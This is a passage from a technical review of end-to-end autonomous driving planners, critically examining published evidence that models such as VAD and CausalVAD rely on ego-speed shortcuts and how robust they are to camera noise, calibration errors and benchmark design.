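| CausalVAD | 0.55 m | 0.69 m | 0.14 m | 25% | 0.54 m |

CausalVAD's gap is less than half as large, and its error in turns is lower than VAD-tiny's error on straight roads. Tang and colleagues see this as a strong sign that the planner has learned general causal laws of driving.

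However, the table's figures are inconsistent. A weighted average must lie between the values it averages, yet each of the two overall errors is lower than the errors for both of its groups. If 13% of the samples were turns, the overall errors should be about 0.79 m and 0.57 m. Rounding can't explain this, because VAD-tiny's overall error is lower than both groups' errors at each of the three horizons. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, an earlier paper with the same first author, has the same problem, with VAD scoring 0.62 m on straight roads and 0.91 m in turns, but 0.61 m overall.

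The overall and group scores may come from different training runs, or from different rules about which samples to include. The straight and turning figures could still be comparable with each other, but a reader can't check this from the published numbers.

VAD-tiny's collision rate, however, falls from 0.48% on straight roads to 0.29% in turns. In the earlier paper, VAD also collides less in turns (0.18%) than overall (0.28%). CausalVAD collides more in turns (0.19%) than overall (0.11%), though its rate in turns is still lower than VAD-tiny's.

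A planned path can be a metre away from the human driver's and still hit nothing, so a higher L2 error doesn't necessarily mean more collisions. Collisions are also rare. At the 3-second horizon, the collision rate in turns is 0.53% for VAD-tiny and 0.41% for CausalVAD, which would be about four and three paths out of 780 samples, so a single scene could reverse the order.

Even the L2 result supports less than Tang and colleagues claim. CausalVAD reduces the error by 36% in turns, but also by 27% on straight roads. A planner biased towards going straight should already do well on straight roads, so correcting that bias shouldn't help much there. Most of the improvement on straight roads must come from something else, such as better object detection or speed prediction, which probably also helps in turns. The bias hypothesis could still explain the extra improvement in turns, if it is larger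 than chance would produce.

### Training in one city and testing in others

Researchers can also group scenes by place. In an early experiment of this kind, Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver, a planner that learns by imitation, only on nuPlan's recordings from Las Vegas, then tested it separately in all four nuPlan cities.

| Test city | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
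|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Across the three unfamiliar cities, the relative loss averaged 53.8% in open loop, 35.1% in closed loop with replayed traffic and 41.5% with reacting traffic. With reacting traffic, UrbanDriver lost 12% of its score in Boston but 68% in Singapore.

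The cities rank in the same order in every test, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the kind of test. In Boston, the open-loop loss was 37%, about three times the loss with reacting traffic. An open-loop score measures how closely a planner matches local human drivers, and a planner may drive acceptably without matching them.

Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute the result in Singapore to traffic keeping to the left there. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to Pittsburgh, where UrbanDriver also lost almost half its score with reacting traffic. They mention elsewhere that Pittsburgh drivers have their own customs about who goes first in a left turn, and that Boston has a lot of double parking. Unfamiliar buildings or light can't have been responsible, because UrbanDriver receives no images.

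Drivers in Las Vegas keep right because the law requires it, and UrbanDriver could not have learned from its training data that the law differs elsewhere. Its failure in Singapore was therefore due to missing information, and calling it causal confusion would be misleading.

The experiment also doesn't test whether Singapore is simply a harder place to drive. One could check by training a second UrbanDriver on the same amount of data from Singapore and testing it there. If it scored about 0.57 with reacting traffic, as the first one did in Las Vegas, the first one's drop to 0.18 would probably be due to unfamiliarity. If it scored only 0.25, most of the drop would be due to the difficulty of the city.

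### Why a gap doesn't prove causal confusion

A planner can do worse in turns for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Turns may be harder for any driver or planner, because the car has to judge gaps in crossing traffic and watch for pedestrians on the road it is entering. The L2 error can also rise even when the planner makes no mistake, because some drivers cut corners and others swing wide.

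The training data may also contain too few turns for the planner to learn them properly. The planner could be using the right inputs, such as the lane and the oncoming cars, but responding to them imprecisely. In that case, more recordings of turns would help.

Causal confusion is a more specific fault than data bias. The planner would have to rely on a spurious cue, such as the car's current direction of travel, even when the lane bends away. More straight driving in the training data would strengthen this reliance.

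All three would produce a gap. Finding no gap doesn't rule out causal confusion either, because a planner may rely on the same spurious cue in both groups. For example, speed predicts the next half second of a steady turn nearly as well as it does on a straight road.

### Designs that could separate the explanations

Researchers can compare scenes of similar difficulty by pairing each turning scene with a straight one that has a similar speed, number of nearby road users and distance to the closest of them. If the gap disappears within these pairs, traffic conditions probably caused it. But no straight scene can match the steering that a turn requires, so some difference in difficulty will remain.

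A reference planner can help with that remainder. A rule-based planner has no training data and so can't have absorbed their bias. Subtracting its gap from the learned planner's gap gives

$$D = \text{gap}_{\text{learned}} - \text{gap}_{\text{rule-based}}$$

If a learned planner loses 18 points in turns and a rule-based one loses 6 on the same scenes, *D* is 12, which is a better estimate of the effect of training than 18. The estimate still assumes that turns are equally hard for both planners, which may be false if the rules handle junctions badly.

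Retraining with a different mix is more informative, because it changes the suspected cause directly. Suppose a researcher trains the same network on three sets of scenes:

| Training set | Straight scenes | Turning scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| More turns | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Less straight driving | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the planner still does much worse in turns after training on 9,000 scenes of each kind, turns are probably inherently harder. If the extra turns close the gap, the original planner either had too few examples of turns or had learned to go straight by default. The last training set helps distinguish these two explanations because it contains no more turns than the original. If the planner trained on it handles turns better, the surplus of straight driving must have been hurting its performance in turns.

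For a fair comparison, each network should train on every turning scene equally often. The researcher should also repeat each training run several times, because two runs on the same data can differ by as much as the effect under study. Even a clear result would show only that the mix of training scenes had given the planner a harmful default. To learn which cue triggers that default, the researcher would have to change cues in the input, for example by falsifying the speed reading.

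None of the comparisons by Li, Tang or Karnchanachari and their colleagues matches scenes or changes their mix. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer in *DriveSuprim*. They found that only 8% of the recorded paths in NAVSIM turn by more than 30 degrees, even though the benchmark filters out many trivial scenes. To even out the mix, they added rotated copies of the training scenes. They joined images from neighbouring cameras into a wide view, cropped it as if the car were pointing up to 30 degrees left or right, and rotated the human's path to match. With these copies included, high-scoring paths became about equally common in all directions.

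They then split the test set by direction and compared their planner with an earlier one, Hydra-MDP++, using EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score.

| Planner | Left turns | Nearly straight | Right turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP++ | 68.7 | 87.2 | 77.7 |
| DriveSuprim | 71.6 | 88.1 | 79.7 |

The improvement is largest in turns, as one would expect if the original mix had been part of the problem. But most of the gap remains, shrinking from 18.5 points to 16.5 for left turns and from 9.5 to 8.4 for right turns. Both planners also score 8 to 9 points lower on left turns than on right turns. This may well be partly because left turns are harder, since they cross oncoming traffic in three of the four cities recorded.

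A rotated scene isn't a real turn. If the original car was driving along a straight road, the copy shows a car that points at the roadside and has to steer back into its lane. This teaches the planner to follow the road rather than its own heading, but adds no examples of giving way at a junction. The remaining gap could therefore reflect a shortage of real turns as well as their difficulty.

DriveSuprim also differs from Hydra-MDP++ in how it selects and scores candidate paths, so the split by direction can't isolate the effect of the rotated scenes. When Yao and colleagues removed only those scenes from training, EPDMS fell from 87.1 to 86.4. They report this only for the whole test set, so it is unclear how much of the 0.7-point drop came from turns.

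## Corrupting the car's own speed and history

A planner with the copycat problem, which driving papers also call the inertia problem, continues whatever the driver was already doing. An average error can easily hide this. Suppose a planner always continues at the current speed, and this is accurate to 0.2 m in 95 of 100 test samples. In the other five, the driver starts braking at 3 m/s² because a van has cut in. The plan is then 1.5 m too long after one second, 6 m after two and 13.5 m after three, or 7 m on average. The mean error over all 100 samples is still only 0.54 m, less than half of VAD's error on nuScenes without ego status.

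Tang and colleagues trace causal confusion back to Muller and colleagues (2005), who trained a network to steer a small off-road robot around obstacles using camera images. Codevilla and colleagues (2019) described the inertia problem in CARLA, where their planner learned to link low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and then had trouble starting again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* named the copycat problem in 2020 and showed a remedy that worked on six simulated control tasks, but its improvement on image-based tasks was not significant.

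### A planner that sees no road

Li and colleagues built Ego-MLP, a simple neural network that plans using only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle and the navigation command, without cameras, lidar or a map. An earlier network, AD-MLP, also used the path driven so far. Li and colleagues dropped that input because a human driver had produced the path, so it might reveal the future path the planner has to predict.

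They compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD-Base, the larger version of VAD. Both UniAD and VAD-Base are end-to-end planners that convert camera images into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid of features and plan from it. Ego status can enter such a planner while it builds the grid or later in the planning module.

| Planner | Where ego status enters | L2 error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
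| Ego-MLP | Its main input | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | BEV grid | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD | BEV grid and planning module | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base | Nowhere | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base | BEV grid | 0.72 m | 0.54% | 2.72% |
| VAD-Base | BEV grid and planning module | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

The full planners match Ego-MLP on the two usual scores, L2 error and collision rate, only when their planning module receives ego status. Without any ego status, their L2 errors are three to four times as large as Ego-MLP's.

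The cameras help somewhat in avoiding curb collisions, especially for UniAD. But Ego-MLP, which cannot see the road, still has a low curb collision rate of 2.93%, about a third of the rate for the rule that continues straight ahead. Its readings come from a car whose human driver has already begun to turn in a bend, so together with the navigation command they probably provide a good deal of information about the road.

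Two planners can reach the same score in different ways, so equal scores don't prove that VAD-Base ignores its cameras. Li and colleagues had to change the inputs to find out whether it does.

### Blank cameras and false speeds

The experiment corrupted either the images or the speed reading given to the official VAD-Base, whose planning module uses ego status. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, which measures how well the planner finds surrounding objects (higher is better).

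| Change | L2 error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Rain in the images | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed × 0 | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |
| Speed × 0.5 | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed × 1.5 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |
| Speed = 100 m/s | 208 m | 9.38% | 27.0% | 45.5 |

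Setting the speed input to zero increases VAD-Base's average error by nearly 6 m, even though detection is unaffected. Blank images add only 9 cm, despite leaving the model unable to detect anything.

The errors also fit a simple pattern. If the car is really moving at speed *v* and the planner simply extrapolates a false reading *kv*, then after *t* seconds its path is wrong by

$$|k-1|\,v\,t$$

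Halving the speed should therefore cause as much error as raising it by half, and zeroing it should cause twice as much. The measured errors are 3.19 m, 3.20 m and 6.16 m. When the speed reading is 100 m/s, the errors after one, two and three seconds are 113, 206 and 306 m, roughly the distances a car would cover at that speed. VAD-Base thus behaves much like a planner that multiplies its speed reading by time.

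The planner still uses the images to some extent. Blank images raise the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and the curb collision rate by half, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the planning "largely unaffected". Differences between the milder corruptions may be due to chance. For example, rain appears to lower the collision rate by 0.04 percentage points, which is two or three paths in 6,000.

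VAD-Base's small L2 loss with blank images is itself a failure. A sound planner that suddenly lost its camera images would slow down or stop, so its path would end up far from the human's. VAD-Base keeps driving, and it scores well on L2 because the human kept driving too.

VAD-Base can learn to use its cameras when it is not given ego status. Blank images raise that version's L2 error from 1.25 m to 4.33 m. Li and colleagues found a related difference in their own BEV-Planner, whose BEV features were most active ahead of the car without ego status, but around the car and often behind it with ego status. Training also converged much faster with ego status. They suspect that the speed reading removed the need to learn much from the images, though they show only four example scenes.

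A planner may still be able to infer the car's speed when the speed reading is withheld. A version of BEV-Planner with neither ego status nor past frames was off by 0.27 m after one second, compared with 0.38 m for a rule that continues straight ahead at the car's true speed. Li and colleagues don't explain this result, but the type of road and the surrounding traffic probably give some indication of speed.

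### Scores that improve for the wrong reason

VAD-Base's curb collision rate falls from 2.47% to 1.23% when the speed reading is set to zero. Li and colleagues explain that the planned path barely moves the car, so it seldom reaches a curb. A reader who saw only this score could wrongly conclude that the false speed reading makes the car safer.

The collision rate rises to 7.98% when the speed input is set to zero, even though a stopped car hits very little. In an open-loop test, however, the other vehicles follow their recorded motion. A car that was following the human driver will drive through the place where the planner has stopped, and the program counts a collision. Some of the 7.98% probably comes from such cases. Li and colleagues warn that the collision rate at 100 m/s is imprecise because the planned path may leave the area for which the program has object positions.

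### Repeating the test on CausalVAD

Tang and colleagues applied the same four false speeds to VAD-tiny and CausalVAD. They conclude that CausalVAD is far more robust and relies more on the external environment. The table gives the published L2 errors on nuScenes, the absolute loss, and the ratio of perturbed to clean error. The relative loss is this ratio minus one, so both give the same ranking of the planners.

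| Speed reading | VAD-tiny | Absolute loss | Multiple | CausalVAD | Absolute loss | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.74 m | | | 0.54 m | | |
| × 0 | 6.94 m | 6.20 m | 9.4 | 4.80 m | 4.26 m | 8.9 |
| × 0.5 | 3.80 m | 3.06 m | 5.1 | 2.84 m | 2.30 m | 5.3 |
| × 1.5 | 4.08 m | 3.34 m | 5.5 | 3.26 m | 2.72 m | 6.0 |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 17.57 m | 24.7 | 6.01 m | 5.47 m | 11.1 |

CausalVAD has the smaller absolute loss in every row. When the loss is measured as a multiple, CausalVAD does slightly worse than VAD-tiny at × 0.5 and × 1.5, slightly better at × 0, and much better only at 100 m/s. That speed is 360 km/h, far above any in the training data, so this row is better evidence about unfamiliar inputs than about inertia.

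Neither measure is quite right for L2 error. The multiple penalises accuracy. If two planners both extrapolate their speed reading and a false reading moves both paths by 5 m, the one with the lower clean error gets the higher multiple. The absolute loss avoids this, but it measures the change in distance from the human's path, which isn't the same as how far the plan moved. The published averages do put limits on that movement. By the triangle inequality, the average distance *d* between the clean plan and the perturbed plan must satisfy

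$$M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{ref}} \;\le\; d \;\le\; M_{\text{new}} + M_{\text{ref}}$$

At × 0, VAD-tiny's path must have moved between 6.20 and 7.68 m, and CausalVAD's between 4.26 and 5.34 m. These ranges don't overlap, so CausalVAD responded less. The same is true at 100 m/s. The ranges do overlap at × 0.5 (3.06 to 4.54 m for VAD-tiny and 2.30 to 3.38 m for CausalVAD) and at × 1.5, so the two planners' paths may have moved equally far under these more believable errors.

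Even taking the absolute losses at face value, CausalVAD's loss is still 75% of VAD-tiny's at × 0.5 and 81% at × 1.5. This modest improvement doesn't support the claim that CausalVAD has largely stopped relying on speed.

The two measures also conflict for collision rates. At × 0, CausalVAD's rate rises from 0.11% to 1.20%, while VAD-tiny's rises from 0.44% to 4.02%. CausalVAD's rate rises by fewer percentage points at all four speeds but by a larger multiple, for example 8.0 against 3.8 at × 1.5. These multiples are fragile because 0.11% is only about seven paths in 6,000. Two more collisions in the clean test would cut CausalVAD's multiple at × 0 from 10.9 to about 8.4, below VAD-tiny's 9.1.

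### The results on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

In the paper's supplement, Tang and colleagues repeat the test on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They trained both planners only on nuScenes, without fine-tuning. The first row below gives the clean scores, and the other rows give the points lost, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Speed reading | NAVSIM, VAD-tiny | NAVSIM, CausalVAD | Bench2Drive, VAD-tiny | Bench2Drive, CausalVAD |
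|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (score) | 80.5 | 87.2 | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| × 0 | 33.4 (41%) | 29.1 (33%) | 30.64 (72%) | 31.78 (64%) |
| × 0.5 | 3.7 (5%) | 3.8 (4%) | 3.52 (8%) | 4.69 (9%) |
| × 1.5 | 15.2 (19%) | 12.9 (15%) | 21.78 (51%) | 21.73 (44%) |
| 100 m/s | 64.6 (80%) | 61.5 (71%) | 39.82 (93%) | 43.34 (87%) |

On Bench2Drive, CausalVAD loses more points than VAD-tiny at three of the four altered speeds, and they are level at × 1.5. Its relative loss is smaller except at × 0.5. A driving score can't fall below zero, so a planner that starts higher has more points to lose, and comparing absolute losses penalises the better planner here. CausalVAD scores higher under every perturbation, which matters more to someone choosing between the two. But it also scored higher with the unaltered speed reading, so this doesn't show that it relies on speed any less.

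The clean and perturbed scores may also come from different sets of runs, in which case some of the loss may have nothing to do with speed. With false speeds, VAD-tiny's success rates are 2.27%, 9.09%, 4.54% and 0%, which correspond to one, four, two and no successes out of 44. CausalVAD's are 4.54%, 15.91%, 9.09% and 0%, or two, seven, four and no successes out of 44. Bench2Drive has 44 kinds of situation, so Tang and colleagues probably ran one route of each kind instead of the full 220. The clean success rates, 14.18% and 19.42%, don't match any whole number of successes out of either 44 or 220.

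CausalVAD scores 58.1 on NAVSIM with its speed input zeroed. Under the PDM formula, a car that makes no progress but gets full marks for everything else scores 7/12, or 58.3, so CausalVAD's score may not indicate partial success.

Halving the speed reading lowers scores surprisingly little on both benchmarks. On NAVSIM, a path half as long would cut the progress term from, say, 0.8 to 0.4, which could lower the score by up to 17 points, yet both planners lose fewer than four. On Bench2Drive, a planner that copied the halved reading would soon bring the car to a stop, because each slowdown would lower the next reading. VAD-tiny, however, loses only 8% of its driving score. Something other than the speed reading must be keeping the car moving, which is hard to reconcile with the nuScenes results, where VAD-tiny's errors grow almost in proportion to the falsified speed.

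### How the false speed gets into VAD-tiny

The supplement describes the VAD-tiny baseline as using no ego-status inputs. If that were literally true, changing the speed reading could not affect its planned path.

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists ego status as an optional input to the planning module but omits it from the main results to avoid shortcut learning. In the paper's table, VAD-tiny's error is 0.78 m without ego status and 0.41 m with it. The supplement misattributes the 0.41 m to VAD-Base, whose error with ego status is 0.37 m.

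But speed can enter in two places, the planning module and the BEV encoder. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* points out that VAD also feeds the car's motion into the encoder, and calls this a strong shortcut to the final plan. In Li and colleagues' comparison, adding ego status only to the BEV grid cut VAD-Base's error from 1.25 to 0.72 m. So a version of VAD that its developers describe as having no ego status may still receive the speed.

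This is probably what happened with the baseline. Its clean error of 0.74 m is close to Jiang and colleagues' figure for VAD-tiny without ego status in the planning module, and far from the 0.41 m with it. The results at a false speed of 100 m/s also fit, since VAD-Base's path was 208 m off when the speed entered the planning module directly, while VAD-tiny's was only 18 m off. *BEVCast* (2026), a newer planner, normalises its ego-motion features before adding them to the BEV grid, which limits the effect of extreme values. If VAD-tiny does something similar, that would explain its smaller error. Autoware Foundation's *autoware_tensorrt_vad*, an open-source driving component based on VAD, lists odometry and acceleration among its inputs, but its documentation doesn't specify where they enter the network.

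If the speed enters through the BEV grid, which also feeds object and map detection, a false speed could make the planner misplace the van as well as extrapolate its own motion. Some of the L2 loss would then come from perception errors. Li and colleagues' detection scores stayed exactly the same under every false speed, which suggests that they changed only the reading in the planning module. Tang and colleagues don't report detection scores with false speeds, so it's unclear how much of VAD-tiny's loss comes from perception and how much from extrapolation.

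It is also unclear why CausalVAD should rely less on speed. The modules it adds work on the representations of objects, map elements and other road users, not directly on the ego status. They might remove traces of speed that have leaked into those representations, but Tang and colleagues don't test this.

Some designers now restrict the planner's access to ego status. *BEVCast* gives its planning module none directly, because the planner would otherwise stop using the images on nuScenes, making a comparison of BEV designs meaningless. The car's speed, acceleration, yaw rate and four earlier positions still enter through the BEV grid. Given how much that route helped VAD-Base, the restriction may reduce the planner's reliance on ego status without eliminating it.

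### How much sensitivity to speed is correct

A planner that responds to a false speed reading isn't necessarily at fault, because a car's current speed restricts where it can be a moment later. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, its speed reading is corrupted to 5 m/s, and it can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s². A planner that relies on the reading should plan to travel at most 6.5 m in the next second, but the human driver travelled 10 m. The L2 error will be at least 3.5 m even if the planner interprets the traffic perfectly, because the recorded path is no longer correct for the input the planner received.

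To have no loss, a planner would have to detect that the reading is wrong and estimate its speed from the images. That would be useful when a sensor fails, but it is a different ability from responding to a van. In the supplement, Tang and colleagues accept that a valid causal model should make larger errors or become less certain when the speed contradicts the car's changing position. They also say that CausalVAD has learned to check its motion against the visual context. Their tables can't show this, because a planner that gives less weight to every speed reading, including correct ones, could also respond less to a wrong one. One way to check would be to repeat the test without the past camera frames. If CausalVAD compares the reading with the images, it should then lose much of its advantage.

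A better test for inertia would change the speed reading and the traffic together. The invented figures below give the distance that two planners' trajectories cover in three seconds, with and without a van cutting in. The car's true speed is 50 km/h.

| Speed reading | Sound planner, clear road | Sound planner, van ahead | Copycat, clear road | Copycat, van ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 42 m | 20 m | 42 m | 41 m |
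| 40 km/h | 33 m | 18 m | 33 m | 32 m |

On the clear road, the false speed reading shortens both planned paths by 9 m, so a test that changes only that reading would make the planners look equally dependent on it. Adding the van distinguishes them, because it shortens the sound planner's path by 22 m with the true reading and 15 m with the false one, but the copycat's by only 1 m with either reading.

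## Noise in cameras, calibration and detections

A copycat planner depends on the speed reading, so falsifying that reading disrupts it directly. Camera noise leaves the reading intact, and a planner that simply continues its current motion may lose little of its score. A small loss under camera noise may therefore mean that the planner still detects a van in the scene, or that the van had little influence on its path even without the noise.

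### How researchers imitate sensor faults

Most studies corrupt clean recordings with a program. In the table, the settings for pixel noise, exposure and fog come from *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), and those for calibration and delay come from *FlowAD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Fault | What the program does | Real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Adds a random number to every pixel, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation 10, 30, 50 or 70 | Electronic noise, amplified in low light |
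| Wrong exposure | Multiplies brightness by 0.4 or 1.6 | A tunnel entrance or dusk; sun glare |
| Fog | Fades each pixel towards the colour of the fog | Light haze or dense fog |
| Calibration and pose error | Multiplies camera and position parameters by a random factor from 0.95 to 1.05 | A knocked camera mount, poor localisation |
| Delay | Replaces the current frame with one up to two steps old | Slow processing or transmission |
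| Detection error | Moves, turns and resizes the boxes around road users | An imprecise detector |

Fog calls for a physical model, because it hides distant objects more than near ones. In the standard model, a pixel showing an object at distance *d* gets the colour

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where *J* is its colour on a clear day, *A* is the colour of the fog and β is the fog's density. Priyadershi and Frtunikj's dense fog corresponds to a visibility of about 100 m. If 5% of the contrast remains at that distance, a car 30 m ahead keeps 41% of its contrast and a van cutting in at ten metres keeps 74%. The van is still easy to see, so a sound planner should still brake.

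Other studies use simpler or more realistic effects. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) generates fog with the imagecorruptions library, which lays a random cloud pattern over the whole image regardless of how far away objects are. *PriorEye* (2026) uses transparent overlays captured from a real camera. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a data set with 12 kinds of corruption at five severities, stores the exact settings with each clip so that others can recreate it. Its severity levels are 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, so level 4 is about three times as severe as level 2.

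Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that they corrupt each frame independently, whereas real faults persist from one frame to the next. A planner that combines several frames can partly average out independent noise, but not a smear of dirt that stays in the same place.

Calibration errors matter because the planner uses the camera's position and angle to work out where objects are. An error of 2° shifts the estimated position of a van 50 m ahead by 1.7 m sideways, about half a lane. Multiplying parameters by a random factor imitates these errors rather poorly. If the program stores directions as angles, a front camera at 0° stays at 0° whatever the factor, while a 5% change turns a side camera at 110° by 5.5°, even though a knock could turn either camera by the same amount. Fang and colleagues instead add errors of 1 m to the car's position and 2° to its heading, together with motion blur.

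### When a smaller drop means a worse planner

In an early test, the detection noise that Karnchanachari and colleagues added to nuPlan lowered UrbanDriver's closed-loop score with reacting traffic from 0.67 to 0.64. The score of a second version of UrbanDriver, trained on noisy detections, fell only from 0.60 to 0.59.

The version trained with noise had a smaller drop in score between the two tests, but it scored lower than the original in both, including the one with the noise it had trained on. Karnchanachari and colleagues conclude that accurate annotations are valuable for training. Alternatively, the network may have learned to give other road users less weight because noise made them worse predictors of the expert's actions. That would explain both the smaller drop and the lower scores, but the experiment doesn't test it.

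This kind of noise also never removes a road user or adds a false one, although such errors are the most likely to change what the car should do. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests both errors on traffic elements such as traffic lights. On the second version of NAVSIM, it shifts the elements' estimated distances, deletes some elements and inserts false ones before the information reaches the planner. It concludes that the planning gains from adding traffic elements don't depend heavily on perfect detection. The gains themselves give this conclusion some support, because they show that the planner was using the elements. Random errors are still a milder test than searching for the detection errors that do the most harm.

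### FlowAD's small losses

FlowAD extends SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, and models how the scene appears to flow past the moving car. Guo, Yang and colleagues compared the two on nuScenes.

| Condition | SparseDrive, L2 error | FlowAD, L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.58 m | 0.52 m |
| Image noise | 0.60 m | 0.53 m |
| Calibration and pose error | 0.65 m | 0.56 m |

FlowAD's error was 0.53 m with delayed frames and 0.57 m with all three faults together. Guo, Yang and colleagues conclude that FlowAD is consistently more robust. The calibration result supports this, since FlowAD's error rose by 4 cm and SparseDrive's by 7 cm. Under image noise, the errors rose by 1 cm and 2 cm, a difference that rounding alone could produce.

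FlowAD's results also include a score that should be more sensitive to inertia. The score counts the frames from a new navigation command, such as "turn left", until the planned position three seconds ahead comes within 0.5 m of the human's. With all three faults, FlowAD's count rises from 0.91 to 2.17 frames, while its L2 error rises by only 10%. Calibration error alone raises SparseDrive's count from 2.30 to 3.22. Both planners take longer to respond when the car has to do something new, and the average error largely fails to reflect this. However, the 0.5 m cut-off is sharp, so a slight general loss of accuracy could also raise the count.

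The small loss from delayed frames is hard to interpret. If the steps are nuScenes' half-second samples, a two-step delay lasts one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m. FlowAD may compensate for the delay, or the latest image may have little influence on the path it plans. It also receives the car's last three positions, which it uses to divide up the images, so it has information about the car's motion that doesn't depend on the camera images.

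### Stable paths, more collisions

Fang and colleagues tested six planners on nuScenes with corruptions at the highest of five severity levels. The table gives the L2 error and collision rate for four of them. The last column combines position error, heading error and motion blur.

| Planner | Clean | Pixel noise | Fog | Snow | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.94 m, 0.29% | 1.38 m, 0.95% | 1.03 m, 0.32% | 1.18 m, 0.97% | 1.68 m, 1.30% |
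| DistillDrive | 0.58 m, 0.07% | 0.80 m, 0.31% | 0.63 m, 0.12% | 0.97 m, 0.44% | 1.14 m, 0.77% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.77 m, 0.29% | 0.62 m, 0.12% | 1.03 m, 0.40% | 1.00 m, 0.26% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m, 0.18% | 0.65 m, 0.25% | 0.64 m, 0.36% | 0.64 m, 0.53% | 0.63 m, 0.19% |

CoIRL-AD is by far the most robust planner by L2 error, but its collision rate doubles in fog and almost triples in snow. It may plan its path mainly from the car's motion and the navigation command, using the images only for corrections that avoid other vehicles. Fang and colleagues don't test this explanation. The near-tripling in snow also amounts to only about 20 more colliding paths in 6,000, possibly from a handful of scenes. If each of those paths were 3 m off, the average L2 error would rise by only 1 cm. But the same snow raises the other three planners' average errors by 26% to 81%, which suggests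 that CoIRL-AD relies less on the images in ordinary frames than they do.

VAD-Base is a clearer example, since replacing its camera images with blank ones increased its L2 error by only 9 cm. A planner can therefore be stable under camera noise because it doesn't rely on the images, in which case its stability is a sign of causal confusion.

L2 error penalises caution in fog, as it does with blank images. Suppose a planner responds to dense fog by braking gently at 1 m/s². After one, two and three seconds, its path is 0.5, 2 and 4.5 m shorter than the human's, or 2.3 m on average. That is about three times the largest loss in the table, so this planner would appear the least robust even though its response was sensible.

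Fang and colleagues' remedy provides further evidence that L2 error and collisions depend on different information. It adjusts a small part of the planner's parameters while the planner runs, using one signal that compares the car's predicted and actual positions and another that rewards confident object detection. With pixel noise, the motion signal alone lowered UniAD's L2 error from 1.38 to 1.29 m but slightly raised its collision rate, from 0.95% to 0.99%. The detection signal alone barely changed the L2 error but lowered the collision rate to 0.83%. Using both signals lowered the L2 error to 1.25 m and the collision rate to 0.72%.

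### Benchmarks that can reward blindness

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, built a benchmark that includes darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur, with 5,689 nuScenes frames for each. They report that planners based on vision-language models, which process both images and text, withstand most of these corruptions better than other planners do. Their measure of path error is

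$$\text{MCL2} = \frac{L2_{\text{corrupted}}}{L2_{\text{clean}}}\left(1 + \frac{\text{invalid outputs}}{\text{samples}}\right)$$

The second factor penalises language models that fail to produce a usable path. But a planner that ignored its cameras and always gave a valid path would score 1, the same as one that perceived the scene perfectly despite every corruption. The paper's version of DriveVLM, one of the vision-language planners, also receives the car's path over the previous two seconds. Image corruption leaves that path intact, so some of DriveVLM's apparent robustness may come from copying it.

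*PriorEye* also gives its planner a second source of information, stored visual data about the location. It reports better EPDMS (the extended NAVSIM score) under camera corruption. This is a sensible way to recover the road layout, but stored data can't show a van that has just cut in, so a good average score doesn't establish that the planner would still brake for it.

Closed-loop tests avoid comparing a cautious planner with a human who had a clear view. *WZPlanner* (2026) runs the same 76 scenarios in CARLA on a clear day, at foggy dusk and on a stormy night, then compares each route's driving scores with its clear-day score. Because fog and dusk occur together, the comparison can't separate their effects. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) perturbs camera and lidar data and records the completion rate, the type of failure, the deviation from the intended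 line and the jitter. None of these measures requires the car to match a human's speed. In closed-loop tests, however, errors also come from how the car executes its plan, and researchers have to separate these from sensor errors.

A study can distinguish robustness from blindness by measuring a planner's response to a specific event with and without noise. Suppose a planner shortens its three-second path by 20 m in response to a van in clear images, and by 15 m in fog. It has kept three quarters of its response. A copycat planner might keep all of its response but shorten its path by only 1 m in both cases, so the study must also report the response in clear images.

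### When the stated reason changes

Alpamayo R1 is a driving model with 10 billion parameters that outputs a path and a short written reason for it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, once with clean images and once under each of eight perturbations, about 18,000 trials in total. In the table below, the error is the average distance from the human driver's path over 6.4 seconds. The last column counts paths that moved more than 5 m from the clean plan, using a measure explained below.

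| Perturbation | Error | Reason changed | Path moved > 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
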